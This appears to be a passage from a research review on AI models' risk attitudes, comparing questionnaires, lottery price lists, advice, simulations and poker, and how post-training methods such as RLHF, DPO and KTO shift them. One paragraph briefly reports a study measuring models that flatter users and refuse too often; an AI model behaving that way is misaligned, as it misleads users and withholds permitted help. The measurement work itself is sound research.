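Leaving ties aside, the chance that the judge finds model A's advice riskier than model B's is 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))), where s is each model's advice score. The judge would therefore find GPT-4.1's advice riskier than GPT-5.4 mini's about 79% of the time, even though GPT-4.1 was much more cautious in the large lotteries. GPT-4.1's questionnaire score doesn't match its advice either, since the score is below average and the advice is the riskiest of all 29 models.

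The practical effect of the questionnaire score is small. Fish and colleagues estimated that with each extra point on the questionnaire, a model recommended the riskier of two courses of action 5 percentage points more often. The models' scores span only 1.3 points, so the most risk-tolerant model would recommend the riskier course about 6.5 percentage points more often than the most cautious one. The user's own risk tolerance made no detectable difference, so there is no sign that the models were just telling users what they wanted to hear.

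Differences between developers also account for much of the correlation between the questionnaire and preferred advice. Claude models score high on the questionnaire and have a relatively mild preference for cautious advice, while most GPT models score lower and strongly prefer cautious advice. Subtracting each developer's average from the published scores cuts that correlation from 0.53 to about 0.09. The correlation with written advice falls only from about 0.40 to 0.34, but with so few models, 0.34 could still be due to chance. The questionnaire may help someone choose between Claude and GPT, but it's less clear that it would help them choose between two versions of Claude.

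Fish and colleagues then tried to predict the advice of seven models released after their main data collection. Two failed the coherence checks. The other five, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fitted the earlier trend. All five come from three developers already in the sample, so this is partly a test of whether each developer's new models behave like its earlier ones. The link between questionnaire answers and advice was stronger when models reasoned for longer. With the least reasoning, the link was no longer detectable for written advice.

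### Why small prizes tell models apart so badly

Fourteen of the 29 models scored exactly −0.017 on the small lotteries, the same as an agent that always maximises expected value. The three lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10, against sure amounts in steps of $1. This agent switches between $2 and $3 in the first list and between $7 and $8 in the third, so the midpoints equal the expected values of $2.50 and $7.50. In the second list, a sure $5 ties with the lottery's expected value. If the agent takes the sure amount, as in the token gamble, the estimate is $4.50, which is too low by 5% of the prize. Averaging this error with the zero errors from the other two lists gives −0.017.

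Fish and colleagues report that models often treat such questions as maths problems. Like the list for the token gamble, these lists are too coarse to distinguish a model that does this from one with no probability weighting and a utility exponent of 0.88.

Prizes of $1,000 or more were necessary to tell the models apart. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored −0.017 on the small lotteries. On the large ones, scored by the share of expected value given up to avoid risk, Grok 4.3 averaged 5% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39%. Paying such prizes to hundreds of people would be too expensive, so the human part of the study had to use the small-prize lists, which work badly for models.

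The five large lotteries offered a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, a 1% chance of $10 million, and a 1% chance of $1 billion. In one published reply, Claude Opus 5 chose a sure $30,000 over the 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Its stated reason was that the user had a 99% chance of winning nothing and couldn't repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the $30,000, while Grok 4.20 took the gamble.

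An agent with the median human parameters from 1992 gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.055 and would take the gamble. If Claude has the same utility exponent, 0.88, its choice implies a weight below 0.006, which would mean it underweights a rare gain that people overweight. Strong utility curvature could also explain the choice, since an exponent below 0.5 is enough with the human weight, and a single choice can't distinguish between the two explanations.

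The two long shots probably dominate the overall score. A model that is risk neutral in the three $1,000 lotteries but values each 1% long shot at a quarter of its expected value scores (0 + 0 + 0 − 0.75 − 0.75)/5 = −0.30, close to the models' average of −0.32. Scoring the long shots separately from the $1,000 lotteries would make these lists better predictors of behaviour.

### Why the questionnaire may do better

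Grok models were relatively risk tolerant in both the questionnaire and the large lotteries, while most Claude models were tolerant in the questionnaire but cautious in the lotteries. For example, Claude Opus 5 found the idea of white-water rafting in high water appealing, provided there was a guide, but turned down the 1% chance of $10 million. Fish and colleagues suggest that in Claude, the questionnaire measures something like openness to experience and the lotteries measure financial caution. But the questionnaire's financial questions alone gave similar results, so this can't be the whole explanation.

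Another possible reason is that the lotteries state every probability, so a model can choose between them by calculating. A career change and most activities in the questionnaire are closer to choices under ambiguity. A model needs some other rule for these cases, and its questionnaire answers may show which rule it uses. If so, the ambiguity indices *b* and *a* might predict advice better than lottery choices do. Nobody seems to have tested this on a language model.

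Questionnaires don't always predict what models do, however. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 questions written for language models, about habits such as flattering users, refusing too often and adding unrequested detail. The models described themselves consistently, but only their answers about wordiness matched their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' personality profiles were coherent but didn't predict their choices. It notes that asking the questions and setting the tasks in separate sessions may be a weakness of such studies. Fish, Sosa and Murthy also asked each question separately, so earlier answers left in view can't explain their positive result.

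Coherent preferences may also have no influence on how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes beat entries written for low-ranked ones in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. The experiment didn't involve risk, but it shows that a theory that predicts held-out choices well in one test can fail in another.

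In games, a model's answers to direct questions only partly predict its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used those preferences to predict the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environmental outcome varied by game and model.

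### Drones, patients and portfolios

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Sun, Min and colleagues, reports more encouraging results on a different question. They gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money between three assets of different volatility. Each model did each task 100 times.

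A model can act boldly because it is risk-seeking or because it fails to detect the risk. To separate these explanations, the researchers also had each model rate the danger from 0 to 100. Suppose two models both rate a patient's danger at 70, but one assigns the second-highest level of urgency and the other the third-highest. The second model is bolder because it assigns less urgency to the same perceived danger. If a third model assigns the third-highest level because it rates the danger at 40, it may have the same attitude to risk as the first model but a different estimate of the danger.

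Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). For each model, they fitted a curve that gives the expected category at each danger rating. The curve's average height is the model's risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly the model responds to danger. The models' ranking by slope changed from task to task. The table lists the models in order of attitude for each task.

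| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Patient | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
| Portfolio | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order in all three tasks. When Grok 4 is included, the order is still identical for patients and portfolios, but the drone task's rank correlation with each of the others is only 0.33 (p = 0.469). Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all three rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, drops from 1.00 to about 0.62, just short of statistical significance.

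The researchers left out Grok 4 because it broke the pattern. That would normally be a serious objection, but the agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance that five models would fall in the same order three times would be 1 in 14,400, or at most 1 in 2,400 after allowing for the choice of which model to drop. However, someone using the result can't tell beforehand whether their own model will behave like the five or like Grok 4. Inconsistency isn't a dependable warning sign. Grok 4's danger ratings for the drone varied a good deal under identical conditions, but Qwen3 Max's varied twice as much, and it still fitted the pattern.

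This pattern could also arise without any risk attitude, if models use the rating scale differently. The method assumes that every model uses a rating of 70 for the same level of risk. A model that habitually gives high ratings but acts normally will seem bold, because its decisions look less careful than other models' decisions at the same rating. If it does this in all three tasks, it will seem consistently bold. In the drone task, models also rate the course after flying it, when they have seen how often they crashed, so a reckless pilot may rate the course as dangerous because of its own mistakes. Asking every model to rate a common set of cases, with known chances of harm, would show how each one uses the scale.

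### Do the two studies conflict?

The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues compared three decisions of the same general kind, while Fish, Sosa and Murthy compared different kinds of test. In the second study, scores on the two questionnaires correlated with each other, as did scores on the four tests based on dilemmas. Both results fit the idea that a model's attitude carries over to similar situations but not necessarily to different ones. Both studies also found that language models differ less from one another than people do.

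Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appear in both sets of results. Claude was more cautious than GPT-5.2 in the simulated decisions about drones, patients and portfolios. It was also more cautious in the large lotteries, scoring −0.51 to GPT-5.2's −0.39, but it was more risk tolerant in the questionnaire and gave riskier advice. For this pair, the lotteries correctly predict which model is more cautious in the simulated decisions, and the questionnaire predicts the opposite. Two models are far too few to support a conclusion, but the comparison is a good reason not to discard lotteries altogether. The best predictor may depend on whether a model is advising someone or acting.

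### Many steps, and more than one agent

In poker, each bet affects the decisions that follow. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play thousands of hands of simulated Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put chips in on about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on between 18% and 23%. When the models played one another, GPT-5.4 became even bolder, Gemini became more cautious, and the other four played much the same way as before.

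Raising the compulsory bet in three steps from 10 to 200 chips, with 1,000 chips per player, made most models more careful. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about five percentage points at each step. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini's play hardly changed. But larger compulsory bets also change which hands are worth playing, and a model may enter many hands because it misjudges its cards. Rong and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate their chances, so their figures don't separate attitude to risk from skill and beliefs.

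The poker study didn't include lotteries either, but four of its six models also appear in the results of Fish, Sosa and Murthy. GPT-5.4, the boldest of these four at poker, gave the most cautious advice. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the closest to risk neutral in the large lotteries but among the most cautious at poker, so you couldn't have identified GPT-5.4 as the boldest player from either the advice or the lottery results.

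An agent's partners also affect how much risk it takes. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adapted a foraging game that 764 people had already played. The player picks one of nine locations, and those further out offer a larger reward but a greater chance of being attacked by a predator. The researchers ran 800 agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that described them as risk averse, neutral or risk seeking. The agents first played alone and then in pairs, where the outcome depended on the midpoint of the two choices. The table compares the average of the choices each type made alone with the average choice in the pair.

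| Pair | Average when alone | Average in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking and seeking | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Seeking and neutral | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Seeking and averse | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Neutral and averse | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Solo choices predicted the joint result fairly well, but pairs with a cautious member took more risk than that member's solo choices implied. The cautious agents moved further towards their partners than the bold ones did, whereas among people the bold partner moved more. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but no such response was detected in the agents. Because the prompts supplied the risk attitudes, the experiment shows how an instructed attitude carries over from solo to joint choices, but provides little evidence about the attitude a model has by default. It also used only one model.

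Hardly any of this evidence involves real tools. The models that played poker or piloted drones read a description of the situation and returned a short command, the portfolios held no real money, and the models only gave advice to the people with dilemmas. Nobody seems to have checked whether models that choose riskier lotteries also take more risks with real tools, such as deleting files without a backup or running untested code on a live server.

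## Do RLHF and other post-training shift these attitudes?

Post-training can make a language model choose more cautiously, but the evidence doesn't show that RLHF in particular does this. The largest reported shift came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Other studies compare base models with their finished versions, which have usually gone through several kinds of training. These studies measure overall caution better than the shape of w(p), and they include no ambiguous bets.

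### What RLHF maximises

In RLHF, the reward model, which engineers train on people's comparisons of answers, gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If one answer scores d higher than another, the reward model predicts that people prefer it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The engineers then adjust the language model, π, to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from the old ones. A smaller β (unrelated to Prelec's β) penalizes drift less. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x, y)/β).

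Maximising expected reward does not by itself make a model risk neutral about money, because the dollars in a prompt are not its reward. If a prompt offers a sure $14 or a 10% chance of $100, each possible answer is a piece of text with a single score, and nobody runs the lottery. If raters prefer the answer that takes the $14, the model gets more reward by taking it. If engineers instead ran the lottery and used the dollars won as the reward, with little or no drift penalty, the model would learn to take the lottery over any sure amount below $10.

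RLHF can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the sure $14, and the old model picks each option half the time. The scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The new model takes the sure amount 60% of the time when β is 1, as the raters do, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

The certainty equivalent and the decisiveness parameter θ can change together. Suppose the old model's log odds of taking the 10% lottery over a sure amount c are 0.2 × (15 − c), so its choices are noisy and switch at $15. Suppose also that the reward model scores the lottery answer higher than the other by 0.1 × (8 − c), so the scores are equal at $8. With β at 0.1, the new log odds are 0.2 × (15 − c) + (8 − c), or 11 − 1.2c. The model now switches at about $9.20, and θ has risen from 0.2 to 1.2. A study that only counts cautious answers can't separate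 the change in certainty equivalent from the change in θ.

Developers probably include few price lists in their training data, so any caution about lotteries would have to generalise from other prompts. Raters may prefer financial advice that includes warnings. A model that learns to decline dangerous requests may also learn to pick options that can't go badly. The people who write example answers may be cautious themselves, and the drift penalty preserves some of whatever attitude the model had before. Claude Opus 5's caution could have come from any of these four sources, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Reasoning training could work against caution by getting models into the habit of calculating expected values, which would fit the nearly linear weighting of reasoning models.

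### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, report the largest shift. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model, on a standard set of 178 questions and answers about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They made one version from each topic and another from all three. They used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, which they describe as the first stage of RLHF. They call the original a "base model", but its developer had already instruction-tuned it.

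Each version was asked 100 times whether it was risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving. The original answered "risk loving" 54 times and "risk averse" 35 times, and refused 11 times. All four fine-tuned versions answered "risk averse" every time. But another table in the same paper, which leaves out refusals, lists the original as 54% risk neutral, 42% risk averse and 4% risk loving. One of the tables may have its labels swapped, so it isn't clear whether the original mostly called itself risk loving or risk neutral.

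The other tasks asked for a rating or a choice.

| | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice of gamble, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Investment in a share fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

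The version trained on all three topics became much more cautious on every task. Results for the single-topic versions were less consistent. The version trained only on helpfulness always called itself risk averse, yet it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the original model did and put more money into shares.

The wording of the bet makes that row hard to interpret. The model had a 67% chance of losing its bet and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount" it bet. If a winner also gets the stake back, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent bets all $10. If the payout includes the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent bets nothing. The fully trained version bet nothing when it had $100 or $1,000, which could be extreme caution or correct arithmetic under the second reading.

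The result is clearer for the choice among six gambles, which ran from 28 for certain to an even chance of 2 or 70. The fully trained version chose an even chance of 24 or 36 in all 100 runs. Assuming power utility and no probability weighting, this implies a risk aversion parameter r between about 1.2 and 3.5, where 0 is risk neutral. But every risky option has even odds, so the choice doesn't separate utility curvature from probability weighting, and the other tasks don't either.

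Ouyang and colleagues also told each version that it was risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. The original's average bet varied from $8.76 to $1.78, depending on what it was told. The fully trained version always bet nothing and chose the second-safest gamble. They conclude that the training created a lasting aversion to risk, but the model may instead have stopped responding to that part of the prompt. The training also seems to have damaged other abilities. The fully trained version's accuracy fell from 70% to 17% on questions about sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles, although its scores for logic and common sense hardly changed.

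The experiment also needed a control, such as the same model fine-tuned on 178 questions about cooking. Without one, we can't separate the effect of the ethical content from the effect of fine-tuning a small model on a few short answers. Ouyang and colleagues checked that the helpfulness and honesty questions don't contain the word "risk", but that rules out only the most obvious link to risk.

They repeated the full training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small Llama and Qwen models. Across all five models, a 10-percentage-point gain on the ethics questions was associated with a fall in risk taking of about 2% to 8%. Each estimate uses more than 2,000 answers, but from only five models. Mistral had the largest gain in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk taking, while GPT-4o hardly changed in either.

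In a practical test, the Mistral versions read 9,348 transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each company would raise its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original to 0.001 for the fully trained version. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. However, they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero, and at least half of the fully trained version's scores were exactly zero, so that version may often have failed to find an answer. A lower forecast also wouldn't by itself show risk aversion, because a forecast of someone else's spending is a belief.

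### Do instruction-tuned models choose more consistently?

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and also tested a mathematical LLM and a reasoning LLM. Each model chose between pairs of random lotteries, with probabilities from 20% to 80% and expected values from $100 to $1,000. The researchers fitted many utility functions to each model's choices and measured how well the best one predicted choices held back from the fitting. They also gave the models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The models took it first with neutral instructions and then with instructions to be cautious or aggressive.

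| | Choices predicted | Score, neutral | Score, cautious | Score, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

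Instruction tuning made both base models' choices more predictable, but that doesn't mean it made them more cautious. Suppose a model picks the option with the higher utility 70% of the time on every question. Someone who knew its utility function exactly could predict only 70% of its choices. If training raises that to 94% without changing the utility function, the model becomes more predictable but its risk aversion stays the same.

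Some signs point to a real increase in caution. With neutral instructions, both instruction-tuned models scored two to four points lower on the risk tolerance test than their base models. The utility function that best fitted both Llama models has a risk aversion parameter that works like r for a single lottery. This parameter rose from 0.9 in the base model to 3.5 in the instruction-tuned one. Instead of an even chance of $100 or $200, an agent with a value of 0.9 would accept as little as about $142, and one with a value of 3.5 would accept $123. However, the base model's choices were so noisy that its value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to 1.9.

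The models' responsiveness to instructions changed more. The gap between the cautious and aggressive scores grew from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. For someone deploying such a model, the system prompt may matter more than the model's default attitude after training.

Wang, Li and Chen conclude that "RLHF-aligned" models, like base models, fit utility theory poorly, but their experiment can't support a conclusion about RLHF. The label seems to refer to the mathematical and reasoning models. They describe the first as instruction-tuned for mathematics and the second as distilled, meaning it was trained on a larger model's outputs. They also describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to match human preferences, which is the purpose of RLHF, yet they count it among the instruction-tuned models that fit well. In addition, the prompt led the reasoning model to answer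 with a single letter, and its output was limited to 50 tokens, so its low score may reflect the format more than its training.

### The St. Petersburg game

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the St. Petersburg game to test whether caution in one gamble carries over to similar ones. In the game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. People nevertheless offer only small amounts to play, and Bernoulli used diminishing utility to explain why.

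The 1992 formulas don't explain a low bid. With the median parameters, the weight on a prize of $2ⁿ shrinks roughly in proportion to 2^(−0.61n), while its value grows as 2^(0.88n). Each further toss contributes more than the one before, so the game would be worth an infinite amount. A low bid is therefore not evidence that a model weights small probabilities as those formulas describe.

Huang and colleagues asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the most they would pay. Most of the models answered without reasoning first. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite bid, with a median of $10. At a temperature of 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. These bids resemble human ones, but the models may just have copied an example, because the researchers asked for a specific number and listed 10, 20 and 100 as examples in the prompt.

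The researchers then changed the game in four ways, each time comparing the bids with an extreme that a model might reach by calculation.

| Change to the game | Extreme bid | Models at the extreme, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends after 20 tosses | $21, the expected value | 25 | 26 |
| The player has $10,000 for 100 plays | $100 per play | 15 | 13 |
| The player has $100 or $10,000 | All $10,000 | 13 | 13 |
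| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The counts include any infinite bids. In the last version, people with better-paid jobs should be willing to pay somewhat more, but most models didn't raise their bids steadily with income.

The first change shortens the game to at most 20 tosses and pays $2²⁰, just over $1 million, if all 20 land tails. The shortened game has an expected value of $21, because each of the 20 tosses contributes $1 and the all-tails case contributes another. The original game pays at least twice as much after 20 tails and the same in every other case. A model that bids $10 for the original and $21 for the shortened version is therefore bidding less for the better game, which neither utility curvature nor cumulative probability weighting can justify. The reported medians and counts imply that at least 11 of the 28 models did this at a temperature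 of 0.7.

A likely explanation is that the models follow expected value when it is a usable number and otherwise make a familiar small bid. The results may exaggerate this tendency because Huang and colleagues left out models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value.

Following a calculation to its limit can also be reckless. A player who pays $100 for each of 100 plays has just over a 1% chance of breaking even, and one who stakes $10,000 on a single game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting it back. The same model can therefore look cautious in the original game and bet everything in a slightly different one.

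Huang and colleagues compared three pairs of Qwen3 models. At a temperature of 0, the instruction-tuned model bid less than its partner in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. Cases at the extreme fell from 17 to 8 out of 42, and cases that matched the expected human pattern rose from 2 to 5. At a temperature of 0.7, the tuned model bid less in 20 comparisons and more in 10. Cases at the extreme fell from 15 to 10, but cases that matched the human pattern also fell, from 3 to 1. Tuning tended to lower bids, but it didn't reliably make the models respond to changes in the game as people would.

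The 48 comparisons come from only three pairs of models, each tested in eight versions of the game, with and without the instruction "Imagine you are a human". One pair may not include a true base model, because the supposed 30B base model lacks the "Base" label that the 8B and 14B base models have in their names, so its developer may already have post-trained it. The researchers also added "Your Answer:" to the base models' prompts, which could have affected the bids. The comparison suggests that post-training reduces extreme bids in this family, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible.

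### Training towards a chosen attitude

Developers can also change a model's risk attitude on purpose. Wang, Li and Chen picked a target utility function, used it to choose between lotteries, and trained the six models on those choices. They compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. DPO trains on pairs of answers and increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model.

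After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with a moderately risk-averse target on 92% of new lotteries and with a strongly risk-seeking one on 98%. Noise in the targets' own choices limited the highest possible scores to 94% and almost 100%. Supervised fine-tuning usually worked less well, with 83% and 92% agreement for the same two targets. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, without any training, didn't help.

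The new attitudes carried over only partly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the risk-seeking version became much more willing to take financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed less. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's attitude carries over best between similar situations. One of the training targets used the value function from prospect theory, with a reference point of $500 and losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains. But it used the stated probabilities unchanged, so even training on this target didn't teach a model to weight probabilities as people do.

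DPO can also fit a model to a particular kind of person. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models made choices that suited a described person's risk profile. The models did reasonably well in simple situations but worse in more complex economic decisions. DPO improved the loss-related parameters.

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths estimated a model's preferences among gambles from its choices, then found a pattern in its internal activity that tracked those preferences. Adding the pattern made the model's answers more risk seeking, and subtracting it made them more cautious. Another possibility is risk-conditioned fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs a level of risk aversion with the choice that fits it. A user could then set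 the level in the prompt, so the developer wouldn't need a separate model for every client.

All these methods use a target that someone chose. They show that a fairly small amount of training can shift a model's choices between lotteries, so ordinary post-training could plausibly do so by accident. They don't show whether it does, because ordinary training data contains no such target. The meta-trained agents that learned to avoid or seek unfamiliar options don't show this either, because their designers chose the rewards that taught them to.

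### A training method named after Kahneman and Tversky

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, is a training method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its name could suggest that it gives a model the preferences of prospect theory, but it borrows only the shape of the value function. DPO needs pairs of answers, whereas KTO needs only single answers that someone has marked as good or bad. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and let z be a reference point based on the model's average drift. The value of a good answer is

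λ_D / (1 + exp(−β(r − z))),

and the value of a bad answer has the same form with r and z swapped and λ_U in place of λ_D. Training raises the total value.

If z is 0 and both β and λ_D are 1, doubling the probability of a good answer raises its value from 0.50 to 0.67. A second doubling raises the value to 0.80, and a third raises it to 0.89. The gains shrink as in prospect theory, but they come from increases in the probability of an answer, not in money. KTO trains the model towards risk neutrality if the feedback marks the expected-value choice as good in every lottery, and towards risk seeking if it marks the riskiest choice as good.

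The ratio of λ_U to λ_D determines how much bad answers affect training compared with good ones. The usual default sets the two equal, which removes even this counterpart of loss aversion. Raising λ_U would increase the penalty on answers that people disliked, but it wouldn't make the model averse to losing money.

KTO leaves out the weighting function because the person judging an answer doesn't see the probabilities of all the answers the model could have given, so she has no stated probabilities to distort. A model trained with KTO could still overweight a 10% chance of $100, but it would have to learn that from the KTO examples or from its earlier training.

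### How to isolate the effect of RLHF

The most direct test would measure one base model before post-training and again after every stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* came close to this with Olmo 3 and found that training on preferences between answers had no systematic effect on the model's choices. But it used only three pairs of lotteries, too few to estimate w(p) reliably, and no ambiguous bets. A fuller test would use lotteries with chances from 1% to 99%, including some where the lower prize is above zero, as well as the six ambiguous bets and the control urn.

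The prompt should be the same at every training stage. Base models often need examples before they answer in the right format, but an example with real numbers could teach them a preference. Wang, Li and Chen avoid this for the reasoning model with a template that replaces the amounts and probabilities with letters and makes A and B each the correct answer once. A researcher could use this template at every stage and directly read the probabilities the model assigns to A and B. If the base model still responds mostly to the order of the options, it has no measurable attitude for RLHF to change, and the comparison has to start at the next stage.

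The researcher should then train several copies of the same instruction-tuned model. One group would get ordinary RLHF, and another would get RLHF with the raters' choices shuffled at random, to show what the procedure does when the ratings contain no information. A third could use the real ratings but leave out every prompt about money, health or danger. If this group became just as cautious as the first, the caution couldn't have come from ratings of advice on those subjects. Each group needs several runs because results can vary with the random seed alone. If runs that differed only in their seed produced valuations of $11, $13 and $15 for a 10% chance of $100, a $2 fall after RLHF would be weak evidence of an effect.

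Measuring both kinds of attitude would help to show what had changed.

| Possible effect of RLHF | Choices between lotteries and sure amounts | Choices between lotteries and ambiguous bets |
|---|---|---|
| More decisive answers | θ rises, switching points stay put | Matching probabilities stay put |
| More caution about money | Certainty equivalents fall | Little change, since both options have the same prize |
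| More use of expected value | w(p) moves closer to p | Depends on how the model estimates the missing odds |
| More distrust of unknown odds | Little change | Matching probabilities fall and b rises |

The raters should answer the same questions as the model. If RLHF passes on their attitudes, the model's certainty equivalents and matching probabilities should move towards theirs, and less cautious raters should produce a less cautious model. If two groups of raters with very different attitudes produce equally cautious models, the caution probably comes from something else in the training, such as the instructions that both groups followed.
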